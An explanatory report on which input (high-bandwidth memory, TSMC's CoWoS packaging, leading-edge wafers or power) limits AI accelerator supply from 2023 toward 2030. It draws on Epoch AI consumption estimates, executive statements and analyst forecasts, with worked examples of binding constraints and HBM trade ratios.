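# Which component will limit the supply of AI chips to 2030: memory, packaging, interconnect, wafers or power

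## What an AI accelerator is made of, and when one input limits output

An AI accelerator is a processor package that trains or runs AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known families, and Amazon and AMD design others. All four companies rely on outside manufacturers. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, makes the processor silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits next to it. Other firms supply the switches, cables and generating equipment that finished accelerators need to operate.

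Since at least 2024, buyers have wanted more accelerators than this chain can deliver. The scarcest input limits how much computing capacity the world can add in a year, and people close to the industry disagree about which input that is. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. A few months earlier, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said he thought that chipmakers lacked finished factory space in 2026 and 2027, and that lithography machines would become the limit by 2028 or 2029.

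### From wafer to running rack

The B300, Nvidia's main data-centre product in late 2025, starts as a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across on which TSMC builds circuits in thousands of steps. TSMC markets the process used for the B300 as 4-nanometre, but it belongs to the company's 5-nanometre family. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to the 3-nanometre family, N3. TSMC cuts each wafer into dozens of logic dies, the rectangles of circuitry that do the calculating. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research institute's dataset on chip components, puts the typical yield of advanced dies, the share that work, at 50 to 85%, with lower yields for larger dies.

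The memory comes from a different factory than the processor, usually in a different country. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of ordinary memory dies (DRAM) with a very wide connection to the processor. A stack of HBM4, the generation used in Rubin, has 2,048 data lines, each running at about ten billion transfers a second, for a total of roughly 2.5 terabytes a second by Patel's calculation. Ordinary DDR5 memory along the same length of chip edge would provide 64 to 128 gigabytes a second. Because a die has limited edge, replacing HBM with cheaper memory would leave much of the processor idle while it waited for data.

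TSMC then joins the logic dies and memory stacks in a step called advanced packaging. Its version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on a layer of fine wiring, close enough to work as one chip. If this step fails, the dies and memory already in the package are scrapped.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships. (The *Methodology* uses ten weeks because it counts from when the wafer is finished, not from when work on it starts.) Packaging happens about eight weeks before shipment, and the memory must be available by then. So a wafer shortfall in January reaches customers around late April. Because of these lags, a quarter's shipments don't correspond to the same quarter's memory output.

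After packaging, the chips go into racks, which in Nvidia's current designs each hold 72 GPUs and draw 120 to 140 kilowatts. Nvidia makes much of the networking equipment, including the switches, while other firms make circuit boards and the optical transceivers that carry data between racks. By Patel's figures, data moves at around a terabyte a second between chips in one rack and around a tenth of that between racks. Networking accounts for 15 to 20% of the cost of a cluster. Electricity comes from the grid or on-site generators. GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi dominate the market for large gas turbines, but many more companies make engines, fuel cells and smaller turbines.

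### The scarcest input sets the total

A given accelerator design needs its inputs in fixed proportions. Half the usual memory and twice the usual packaging do not make a B300. Economists write this as

output = min(logic / *l*, memory / *m*, packaging / *p*)

where the words stand for the amount of each input available in a period and the small letters for the amount that one accelerator needs. The smallest of the three ratios is the output. The input behind it is the binding constraint, and whatever the others have left over is slack.

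Here is an invented industry, with monthly figures:

| Input | Available | Needed per accelerator | Accelerators it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 10,000 wafers | 1/20 of a wafer | 200,000 |
| Memory | 1,200,000 HBM stacks | 8 stacks | 150,000 |
| Packaging | 12,000 wafers | 1/15 of a wafer | 180,000 |

This industry makes 150,000 accelerators a month because it has only enough memory for that many. Its packaging lines could handle 180,000. Adding 10% to packaging capacity would raise that limit to 198,000 but leave output at 150,000, while adding 10% to the memory supply would raise output to 165,000. With 30% more memory, there would be enough for 195,000 accelerators, but packaging would limit output to 180,000.

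The small letters can move as well as the large quantities. Nvidia's H100 carried 80 gigabytes of HBM and the B300 carries 288, so *m* went up 3.6-fold in a few years without anyone closing a memory factory. Yield matters here in a slightly surprising way. Because a failed package destroys the memory inside it, Epoch AI divides each chip's memory requirement by the packaging yield. Raise that yield from 90% to 95% and the same supply of memory finishes 5.6% more accelerators. In the invented industry, then, a new packaging line would be useless while a better-run one would help. (How much room is left varies: Epoch has the older form of CoWoS already at 95 to 99%, and the form that Blackwell uses somewhat below it.)

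Spare capacity is hard to measure in practice. Epoch estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used 97% of the world's HBM by value and 84% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2025. These figures suggest that memory limited output while packaging had spare capacity. But Epoch warns that the remaining 16% of CoWoS capacity may reflect use by customers it does not track, as well as errors in its model, and that its memory estimate for that quarter depends heavily on assumptions about inventories.

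Inventories also make the formula less accurate over a month than over a year, because a company with a stockpile can keep shipping for a while during a shortage. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, some of it memory it had bought ahead of need. Finished accelerators can also wait in a warehouse for a building or a power supply, so they count as chip industry output before anyone can use them.

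### Soft shortages, hard shortages and near ties

How much a shortage limits output also depends on who else uses the input. A constraint is soft if buyers can relieve it without new capacity, by outbidding other users or substituting something else, and hard if they can't.

Leading-edge logic seemed to be a flexible limit on accelerator output in 2025. The four big accelerator designers used more than 90% of both HBM and CoWoS, by Epoch AI's estimate, but only about 12% of 3- to 5-nanometre output, and Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than all four together. If contracts allowed, an accelerator designer short of wafers could pay TSMC more to make its chips in place of some phone chips. Other buyers used so little HBM and CoWoS that higher bids for those mostly moved supply from one accelerator company to another.

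DRAM supply is partly flexible. According to Patel, phones, PCs and other consumer devices still account for more than half of memory demand, so memory makers can move wafers from them to HBM, although each wafer then yields only a third to a quarter as many bits. Patel's statements conflict on how much more capacity can be moved. At one point he says that phones and PCs have no more to give up to AI, but he later forecasts that expensive memory will roughly halve smartphone sales by 2027 and release DRAM for accelerators. The second claim is more specific, and if it is right, memory makers can still shift some supply to AI. Electricity is flexible in a different way, because a builder who can't get a grid connection can often generate power on site at a higher price.

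The invented industry above has more idle capacity than a sensible supplier would tolerate for long. Packaging tools earn nothing while they wait for memory, so suppliers try to find out what everyone else is building. TSMC asks its customers, and the cloud companies that buy from them, about their plans. It also checks the progress of data centres and racks so that its chips do not end up in storage. The Taiwanese outlet NOWnews reported in *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* that by October 2026 TSMC had sent teams to the United States to look at construction and power supply, and Wei called the results encouraging.

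Planning of this kind brings the ratios closer together. Suppose the packaging company in the example had known that memory would stop at 150,000 accelerators, and had built for 155,000. Ten per cent more memory would then raise output by only 3.3% before packaging became the limit. In a near tie like this, a packaging manager and a memory buyer can each report a real shortage, and fixing either one alone would raise output very little. So Wei and Patel may not be contradicting each other.

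Suppliers' plans also depend on guesses about demand, and those guesses determine which input runs short. Wei said in July that he believes each customer's forecast but can't add them up, because the total would exceed actual demand, so he discounts it. Patel thinks this discounting is the problem, because each supplier builds a little less than its customer asked for, and the companies furthest up the chain, which make the factories' machines, plan the most cautiously.

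### One gigawatt as a common unit

Wafers, memory stacks and megawatts need a common measure. Patel offers one, in the form of a recipe for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips:

- about 55,000 N3 wafers
- about 6,000 5-nanometre wafers
- about 170,000 DRAM wafers

The gigawatt here is the power the computing equipment draws. Cooling and electrical losses add another 20 to 30% to what the site has to supply. He puts the total cost at around $50 billion. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped about 400,000 N3 wafers in the last quarter of 2025, so one gigawatt would take roughly a seventh of that quarter's output. A gigawatt also takes three DRAM wafers for every N3 wafer, which helps explain why a boom in processors so quickly caused a memory shortage.

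These are one analyst's round numbers, given in conversation before Rubin had shipped in volume. They do not separate HBM from the ordinary memory in the same servers, and they leave out packaging. A chip with more memory per watt would need a different mix of inputs. The numbers are accurate enough to show whether a supply forecast is off by a factor of two, but not to settle a dispute over 10%.

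### How long new capacity takes

The lags above are the time one accelerator spends on existing production lines. Lead time, by contrast, is the wait between a decision to add capacity and the first usable output from it, and it varies widely along the supply chain. The figures below are not perfectly comparable because some cover only construction.

| Capacity | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging line | Shorter than a chip factory; CoWoS capacity more than quadrupled between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025 | Patel; Epoch AI |
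| Memory factory | About 2 years to build | Patel |
| Logic factory | 2 to 3 years to build, then 1 to 2 years to reach full output | Wei, quoted by SemiWiki |
| EUV machine | Many months to ship, reassemble and test one; about 2 years to expand production | Patel; an analyst on the July call of TSMC |
| Data-centre building | Under a year, and as little as 8 months | Patel |
| Grid connection | No typical wait; queues and permits push about half of new capacity to on-site power by 2030 | Patel |

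The evidence for two of these rows is weaker than it looks. The packaging entry is inferred from how fast capacity has grown. Capacity that multiplies this fast can't depend on four-year projects, but we can't tell from the growth when TSMC made the decisions behind it. The two years for EUV (extreme ultraviolet lithography, the patterning step for the most advanced chips) come from the remark that ASML, the only maker of the machines, had just announced an expansion for 2028. That is a planned date, which ASML's suppliers also have to meet.

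The logic row may be too pessimistic for a company that is building quickly. In October 2026 TSMC said that it would build another N3 factory in Tainan, with volume production in the first half of 2028, according to NOWnews. That is 15 to 20 months from the announcement, well under Wei's own rule of thumb. Part of the difference is probably in what is counted, since companies often prepare a site before they announce it, and a factory starts volume production well before it reaches full capacity. Once a building is finished, installing and tuning the machines takes months more. TSMC had completed its second Arizona factory by October 2026 and expected high-volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, as Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reported.

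The supply of memory and leading-edge wafers in 2027 depends mostly on buildings that companies had already started by the autumn of 2026, plus whatever extra output they can get from existing ones. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools to N3 work, and Micron has bought a factory in Taiwan from a maker of older chips because that was quicker than building one.

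## Which component limited output from 2023 to 2026

Advanced packaging limited accelerator production in 2023 and again around the start of 2025. Memory was the tighter constraint for most of the rest of 2025. Analysts and executives have not agreed on the limiting component for 2026, naming memory, N3 wafers and packaging within a few months of each other.

Epoch AI's estimates of who used which components cover only 2024 and 2025. For 2023, the best sources are analysts writing at the time. The evidence is thinnest for 2026, for which there are company statements and trade reports, many from firms with a commercial interest.

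### 2023: processor dies waiting for packaging

*AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, July 2023) described packaging as the one obvious bottleneck in the supply chain. Phone and PC sales had slumped, TSMC was using less than 70% of its 5-nanometre capacity, and Nvidia had no trouble getting wafers for its H100. Nvidia ordered many of them well before TSMC could package them. TSMC stored the almost finished wafers in a "die bank" and kept them on its own books until packaging capacity was available. This stockpile is unusually direct evidence that packaging was limiting output.

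The slump in phones and PCs freed little packaging or memory capacity, because AI chips already took most of the world's CoWoS and HBM. Patel and colleagues thought accelerator makers had absorbed all the slack by the first quarter. Wei said at the time that a customer had phoned him within the previous two days to ask for a big increase in CoWoS. HBM was limited too. SK Hynix made over 95% of HBM3, the generation most H100s used, so if packaging capacity had suddenly doubled, a memory shortage might soon have limited output.

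Wafers can't have been in tight supply in mid-2023, because close to a third of the relevant capacity was idle. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* page nevertheless describes wafers, CoWoS and HBM as all in tight supply since 2023.

### How Epoch AI estimates consumption

Accelerator companies don't publish unit numbers, so Epoch AI starts from revenue. It divides each designer's accelerator revenue by estimated prices, allowing for the product mix, to get a number of chips. For Nvidia and AMD it then adds chips and parts still in inventory. It converts the total into components using each chip's specifications:

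wafers = chips / (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

HBM = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte / packaging yield

HBM is measured in dollars because public figures for the size of its market are in dollars. Yield strongly affects the wafer count because a chip with a die yield of 50% takes 1.7 times as many wafers as one with a yield of 85%.

Epoch then divides by its estimates of world supply. For wafers, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process family by an estimated price per wafer (about $20,000 for N3), then scales up the result, assuming TSMC has about 90% of the market. For CoWoS, it interpolates linearly between analysts' estimates of year-end capacity. For HBM, it relies mainly on Micron's statements that the market was worth about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

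Nearly all of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks a random value for every input, with values near the best guess most likely, and calculates the resulting shares. Epoch AI publishes the median result, with an interval that contains 90% of the results.

Epoch has published three slightly different versions of the shares that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used. Beside the headline estimate there are the figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which announced an interactive version of the data, and those in the *Methodology* behind the explorer:

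| Component | Headline estimate, 2025 | *Methodology*, 2025 | Explorer announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | Over 90% | About 87% | 80 to 85% after TSMC's expansion |
| HBM | Over 90% | About 90% | Nearly all in the second half of 2025 |
| Advanced logic | About 12% | About 10% | About 11% over 2024 and 2025 |

Most of the difference comes from the choice of period, since the two estimates of how many wafers the four companies used are almost the same. The headline estimate applies a 16-week lag for logic, so it divides by the 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers that TSMC and others made between about September 2024 and August 2025. Its 12% share is roughly 400,000 wafers. The *Methodology* divides by output in calendar 2025, which was about 3.8 million wafers, and its 10% share is 380,000.

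The same thing happens with CoWoS, where capacity was growing even faster. The announcement's 80 to 85% also leaves out the first quarter of 2025, when the share was at its peak. Its 11% for logic is harder to explain, because the *Methodology* has 7.1% for 2024 and 10% for 2025, which would average about 9%. The announcement may rest on an earlier version of the model. All of these discrepancies are much smaller than the gap between logic and the other two.

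### From packaging to memory, 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates show that packaging was tightest in late 2024 and early 2025. The four designers used an estimated 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC raised capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 during 2025, and the four designers' share fell to between 83% and 86% in the remaining three quarters.

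The average covers two versions of CoWoS. The older one, CoWoS-S, mounts the dies on a single slab of silicon. Blackwell, Nvidia's generation of that year, needed CoWoS-L, which replaces the slab with small silicon bridges and allows larger packages. According to industry reports in mid-2025, stocks of CoWoS-S were building up while CoWoS-L remained in short supply. Packaging could therefore still have been limiting Nvidia's newest chips even though about 15% of total capacity looked spare.

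The supply of memory tightened as the packaging shortage eased. The four designers' share of HBM rose from 64 to 68% throughout 2024 to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. It rose partly because each chip contained more memory and partly because the American export controls of December 2024 shut out most Chinese buyers.

The annual figures show roughly how much the second cause mattered. Nvidia's share of HBM rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, while the combined share of all four companies rose from 66% to 90%. Both gains were about 24 percentage points, so AMD, Google and Amazon together held about the same share as before, and Nvidia's gain matched the share lost by buyers that Epoch doesn't track, many of them Chinese. The rising share therefore partly reflects a change of customers and exaggerates how much the world market tightened. There was still a real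 shortage, because the makers sold out even as the market nearly doubled in value.

Other analysts' estimates are close to Epoch AI's. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, put the four companies' combined share of HBM in 2025 at 95%, compared with Epoch's 90%. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and Epoch estimated 187,000. The estimates for Google in 2025 differ more, at 96,000 wafers from JP Morgan and 81,000 from Epoch, though JP Morgan's figure may include chips that Broadcom makes for other customers.

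### What a high share of consumption proves

Accelerator companies used a high share of HBM and CoWoS supply, so there were few other users left to outbid. That share doesn't show that more HBM would have led to more accelerators. For example, if a bracket fit only AI server racks, accelerator companies would use 100% of the world's supply every year, even if the factory could double production in a week.

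A low share does not necessarily mean there was spare supply. The four designers left 36% of HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, to others in the last quarter of 2024, but very little of it was spare because Chinese companies were stockpiling before the controls took effect. TSMC's advanced logic lines were also busy in 2025, mostly with phone and PC chips, and Epoch AI calls logic a "softer constraint" in these years.

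Consumption also includes components that added no computing power that year. Epoch AI estimates that export restrictions in April 2025 left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 finished H20s, a chip for the Chinese market, that it couldn't sell. Reuters reported another 700,000 or so H200s in stock at the end of the year. All of these had taken up packaging capacity and memory. HBM that Nvidia bought and put in storage counts as consumed too, so the 97% for the last quarter of 2025 partly measures buying ahead. (Companies do that when they expect a shortage, so it is still evidence of a kind.)

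Epoch's own list of limitations is long:

- Companies report revenue by business segment, and the split between chip models is an estimate. So are many of the chip specifications and yields.
- Nvidia and AMD don't disclose how much of their inventory belongs to accelerators, or what it consists of. The headline estimate assumes that half of Nvidia's unfinished stock had reached packaging, and the *Methodology* assumes 70%.
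- The model leaves out stocks held for Google and Amazon, which probably understates their use, especially of HBM.
- Quarterly figures depend on assumptions about timing and are less reliable than annual ones. For CoWoS in the first quarter of 2025, many runs of the simulation have the four companies using more than the total supply.

If Epoch has overestimated the number of accelerators by 10%, all three shares are too high by the same proportion, and the ranking doesn't change. An error in the supply figures matters more, because it affects only one component and could change the ranking. The supply figures for CoWoS come from outside analysts, since TSMC doesn't publish its capacity.

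The data also exclude everything after the finished package, including networking, cooling and electricity, so we can't tell from them whether accelerators sat unused in 2025 because there was no powered building to put them in.

### 2026: three candidates

In 2026 leading-edge wafers were no longer easy to get. Google's newest TPU and AMD's MI350 already used TSMC's N3 process, and Nvidia's Rubin joined them, competing with Apple's phone chips for capacity. TSMC's plans are good evidence of the pressure on supply. On the company's October call, Wei said that TSMC doesn't usually add capacity to a process once that process has reached its target, but that it was building three new factories for N3 and had decided on a fourth. A month earlier, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) had reported simultaneous shortages of N3, N2 and packaging.

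Others thought that memory was still the limit. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, which covers the first half of 2026, cites a June TrendForce report that TSMC's shortfall in CoWoS would narrow from about 20% early in the year to 10% by the end. Accelerators stayed scarce anyway, and the note concludes that the constraint had moved to HBM. This is reasonable, although CoWoS would still be 10% short at the end of the year. The note also claims that a memory maker's place on Nvidia's list of approved suppliers now matters more than its capacity. That may be true for the memory maker, but approval mostly decides which maker gets the order. If Nvidia has approved all three large makers, as it did for HBM4 in June, and memory is still short, the makers lack capacity or good enough yields.

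By late October the news about packaging had worsened. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed another TrendForce report, which TSMC had not confirmed. Equipment that used to arrive in three to six months was taking as long as eight. Blackwell also took three to four times as long to test as the generation before it, and Rubin perhaps seven times as long, which ties up equipment for longer. The June and October reports don't strictly conflict, because a shortage can shrink and still be bad enough to support a price rise.

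Estimates of packaging capacity differ. Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC veut augmenter ses tarifs* (2026) gives a Goldman Sachs estimate of about 106,000 wafers a month for 2026 and another estimate of more than 130,000. Both could describe the same expansion if the first is an average for the year and the second is the level near its end. For example, a company that grows steadily from 70,000 wafers a month to 140,000 over the year averages 105,000.

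Nvidia's statements in November suggest that memory was not what limited its output. Colette Kress, its finance chief and then also its interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had secured its memory supply and packaging capacity, according to a Taiwanese report of the call. She wanted to speed up the expansion of supply for wafers, packaging and substrates, the small circuit boards underneath the package. Epoch AI counts substrates among "auxiliary" parts and doesn't track their supply, so its data would not have shown a substrate shortage.

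Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months. Multiyear memory agreements account for most of the increase, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware). Memory that Nvidia has reserved is not available to anyone else. It is quite possible that wafers or substrates limited Nvidia at the end of 2026 while memory limited some of its competitors, in which case no single component limited the whole industry. The public evidence doesn't settle this, and Epoch has no consumption figures for 2026 that could.

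The overall shortage was probably smaller than some headlines implied. *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that Nvidia could meet only about 70% of demand. But Nvidia was forecasting revenue growth of about 70% for its next fiscal year, and had indicated that growth would be roughly 100% if supply were unlimited. Those figures imply that it could meet about 85% of demand (1.7/2.0). The reported 70% may be a growth rate mistaken for a share of demand, or the 70% and 85% figures may refer to different periods.

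Nvidia has since raised the growth forecast to 75%, which would bring the figure to about 88%. An analyst at a UBS event around the start of December asked Kress for a new estimate of unconstrained demand, but she didn't give one. She said "We still need more" and that demand remained well above what the 75% plan would supply, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Says AI Demand Still Outstrips Supply Despite Export Controls*.

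## The view that memory will stay the limit to 2030

SK Hynix, which makes about half of the world's HBM, expects memory to be in short supply for the rest of the decade. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told Reuters in July 2026 that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history, and that demand would exceed his company's capacity "even beyond 2030" (TechCentral, 2026).

Kwak does not expect output to fall, but he expects a worse shortage because he thinks demand will grow faster than supply. On its October earnings call, SK Hynix said it expected the DRAM market to grow by a mid-20s percentage in 2027, about as fast as in 2026 (조, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지 지속 전망*). Supply limits the market to that growth.

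Most of the forecasts below are about DRAM in general, which also goes into phones, PCs and ordinary servers. DRAM could stay in short supply for years even if packaging, wafers or power limited the supply of AI chips.

### How long the forecasters expect it to last

Kwak was less certain in August, when he told reporters that nobody knew exactly how long the shortage would last, though he still expected it to run to the end of 2030 (Borecraft, *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs*, 2026). The company's October results statement repeated the 2030 date and attributed slow supply to the technical difficulty of the newest processes and the time needed to build factories (SK hynix, 2026). Chey Tae-won also expects a shortage through 2030 (Maruccia, *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*), but he chairs SK hynix's parent, SK Group, so his opinion is hardly independent.

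SK Hynix also said in October that HBM demand was double what it could supply and that it had sold out of HBM and DRAM until 2029 (CNA, *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit*). "Sold out" is an overstatement, because the company was counting quantities it was still negotiating as well as signed contracts (이, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 사실상 완판*). The signed contracts cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The demand figure may also be too high, because a customer who expects to receive half an order has a reason to ask for twice as much, or to ask several suppliers for the same memory.

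Micron has forecast shortages only through 2028. In early October its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that the market would be tighter in both 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and that he had no "line of sight" to a balance between supply and demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit* (2026). At the end of November the head of Micron's Japanese subsidiary, Kota Nosaka, told Nikkei much the same and added that buyers were getting only about half the DRAM they asked for, according to TuttoTech's *La carenza di memorie DRAM peggiorerà secondo Micron* (2026).

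Forecasters who don't make memory chips mostly name earlier dates. UBS expects DRAM to be undersupplied until at least the second quarter of 2028. Team Group, a Taiwanese company that buys memory chips and sells modules, doesn't expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks a surplus is unlikely even by 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Musk warned of a chip glut from China in 2028*. As a buyer, he has no reason to talk up memory prices, but he gains if investors believe that demand for AI hardware will last.

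Analysts cited by Nikkei Asia made the most quoted estimate, that supply would meet about 60% of demand by the end of 2027. Maruccia applies this to HBM. He also reports that makers would have to raise output by about 12% a year for two years to close the gap, while the research firm Counterpoint expects about 7.5%. These figures can't all describe the same market, because two years of growth at 7.5% instead of 12% would leave supply at about 92% of demand, not 60%.

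Perhaps the growth rates count wafers for all DRAM, and the 60% refers to HBM alone. That would also help explain why Counterpoint's 7.5% is much lower than the mid-20s percent growth that SK Hynix expects, since newer processes fit more bits on each wafer. We can't tell without the underlying model, so we shouldn't rely much on the 60%.

### The trade ratio

A bit of HBM takes up much more wafer area than a bit of ordinary DRAM. The dies are larger, partly because they need room for vertical connections through the stack and for a very wide interface. Makers also lose some good dies during stacking. The trade ratio is the wafer area needed per bit of HBM, including these losses, divided by the area needed per bit of ordinary DRAM. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) put it at roughly 3 to 1 in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article from March. They expected it to approach 4 to 1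 with HBM4 and to rise further with the version after that.

Suppose an ordinary wafer holds 1,000 good dies of 16 gigabits each (a round number chosen for the example), and a memory maker moves 100,000 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM:

| | Trade ratio 3 to 1 | Trade ratio 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM lost | 1,600 million gigabits | 1,600 million gigabits |
| HBM gained | 533 million gigabits | 400 million gigabits |
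| Net loss of memory | 1,067 million gigabits | 1,200 million gigabits |
| Accelerators supplied, at 288 gigabytes each | About 231,000 | About 174,000 |

The lost DRAM could have supplied 12.5 million PCs with 16 gigabytes each. If each gigabyte of HBM takes the place of 4 gigabytes of DRAM instead of 3, giving up the same amount of DRAM yields a quarter less HBM. A maker would then need a third more wafers to keep its HBM output level.

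This matters for 2027 because SK Hynix expected HBM4 to become its main HBM product in the last quarter of 2026. Root.cz's *Generální ředitel Micronu*, summarising a report on Micron's results, says HBM made up about 20% of production in 2026 and will reach 30% in 2027. It doesn't specify whether these are shares of wafers or bits, but wafers fit better. Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM was about 9% of DRAM demand in bits, which would take about 22% of the wafers if HBM needs three times as many wafers per bit.

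Raising HBM's share of a fixed number of wafers from 20% to 30% would give it 50% more wafers. If the ratio rose from 3 to 4 at the same time, HBM output would increase by only 12.5%. The real increase should be larger, because total wafer output is growing, newer processes are denser, and some of the 2026 production was already HBM4. Still, HBM output can grow much less than the number of wafers used to make it.

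### Why HBM supply grows slowly

Memory makers lack cleanroom space, the finished factory floor that new tools need. To relieve the shortage in 2026, they would mostly have had to start building around 2024. Jim Handy, an analyst at Objective Analysis, told The Korea Times' *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (2026) that production reflects demand projections from two years earlier, which turned out too low. SK Hynix made an operating loss in 2023, so it had little reason to build for a boom of this size.

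Existing factories have little spare capacity. Nosaka said Micron's Hiroshima plant was running day and night. Micron plans to open more cleanroom space in 2028, but output from it will rise gradually. Meanwhile, makers can produce more bits in the same floor space by moving to denser processes, as SK Hynix is doing. This probably accounts for much of the growth expected in 2027.

After making the wafers, memory manufacturers stack and test the dies. Google's and Amazon's newest accelerators are moving from stacks of eight DRAM dies to stacks of twelve, according to Chiam and colleagues. Taller stacks give each package more memory but can fail in more places. If each layer has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, about 92% of eight-die stacks and 89% of twelve-die stacks work. At 98% per layer, those shares fall to about 85% and 78%. Real production is more complicated because manufacturers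 test dies beforehand and include some spare circuitry, but a small drop in the survival rate per layer still causes a much larger drop in the share of stacks that work.

The supply of usable memory also depends on speed. Nvidia wanted each data line of its HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits a second. Chiam and colleagues reported in March that memory makers were struggling to reach this speed at acceptable yields, and that Micron was behind SK Hynix and Samsung. A stack that runs at 10 gigabits a second may hold just as much data and still fail the buyer's test, so the usable supply for a given accelerator can be smaller than the number of working stacks.

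Nvidia can partly lift this last restriction itself. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) claims that Nvidia cut the memory bandwidth of its Rubin chips by 13% so that more HBM4 would qualify. A 13% cut from 11 gigabits per second per line would leave about 9.6. The article is a weak source for such an important decision, but the claim fits with Nvidia's approval of all three makers by June. If the claim is true, Nvidia gave up some performance to get more chips out, an option it would not have had if the limit were an unbuilt factory.

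### Can phones and PCs release enough memory?

One objection is that falling sales of phones and PCs could free enough DRAM to ease the shortage without new factories. Chiam and colleagues modelled cuts of 10%, 25% and 50% in consumer shipments.

In the 25% case, the freed memory equals about 7% of total DRAM demand in 2026 and nearly 80% of that year's HBM demand. The second figure makes the objection look very strong, but it compares ordinary bits with HBM bits. To get HBM, makers have to change what they produce on the wafers, and the trade ratio applies. The last two columns below make that adjustment, using the total HBM demand implied by the 80% figure:

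| Cut in consumer shipments | DRAM freed, million gigabits | Share of all DRAM demand | HBM those wafers could make at 3 to 1, as a share of 2026 HBM demand | The same at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,076 | About 3% | 11% | 8% |
| 25% | 27,690 | About 7% | 27% | 20% |
| 50% | 55,390 | About 14% | 53% | 40% |

So if consumer shipments fell 25% and every freed wafer went to HBM, those wafers could supply about a fifth to a quarter of 2026's HBM demand. That would be useful, but much less than 80%.

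Memory makers can't turn finished phone memory chips into HBM, so they have to switch at the start of production, months before the stacks are ready. They also need spare stacking and testing capacity, and their HBM has to meet the buyer's speed requirement. Finally, they need a financial reason to switch. By March, margins on ordinary DRAM had matched or exceeded those on contracted HBM, and Chiam and colleagues thought buyers would have to pay more to get extra HBM wafers.

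Servers compete for the memory that consumer devices no longer need. Chiam and colleagues expected server demand to more than offset weak sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices for two years. Their base case was a 10 to 15% fall in consumer shipments, which they thought makers had already planned for. If so, the memory in the 10% row was already in the supply plans and would not relieve the expected shortage.

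Still, the objection is stronger than the HBM columns suggest, because AI servers also need a lot of ordinary DRAM. Each Vera processor in Nvidia's Rubin racks comes with 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as its predecessor. A rack's 36 Vera processors have about 55,000 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, while its 72 GPUs have about 21,000 gigabytes of HBM. Even at a trade ratio of 4 to 1, ordinary DRAM accounts for about 40% of the rack's DRAM wafers. Vera uses low-power DRAM, the type found in phones, so makers can redirect wafers to it without the drop in gigabytes per wafer that comes with switching to HBM.

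How much relief this brings depends on how far consumer sales fall. Patel forecasts that smartphone sales will roughly halve by 2027, which is much more drastic than his own firm's March base case. A fall that large would free a lot of memory, though less than the table's 50% row shows, because that row also covers other consumer devices. SK Hynix also expects phone and PC shipments to fall in 2027, but says AI demand will make up for it.

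The March article calls N3 wafers one of the biggest constraints on accelerators, possibly the biggest, and memory the next one. It says accelerator designers who obtained more N3 wafers would soon have to look for more HBM. This is close to the near tie described earlier, and it is a weaker claim than that memory will stay the limit to 2030.

### Who gains if buyers believe it

Memory makers benefit when people believe that the shortage will last, because investors pay more for their shares and customers accept higher prices and longer contracts. Kwak forecast the worst year in history on the day SK Hynix began trading on the Nasdaq. The company's Korean shares rose 10.9% after the October results but were still just over 50% below their mid-year peak (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). This suggests that many investors weren't convinced the shortage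 would last.

Acer's chief executive, Jason Chen, has accused suppliers of hyping the shortage to protect their margins. Acer has a financial interest too, because it buys memory for its PCs.

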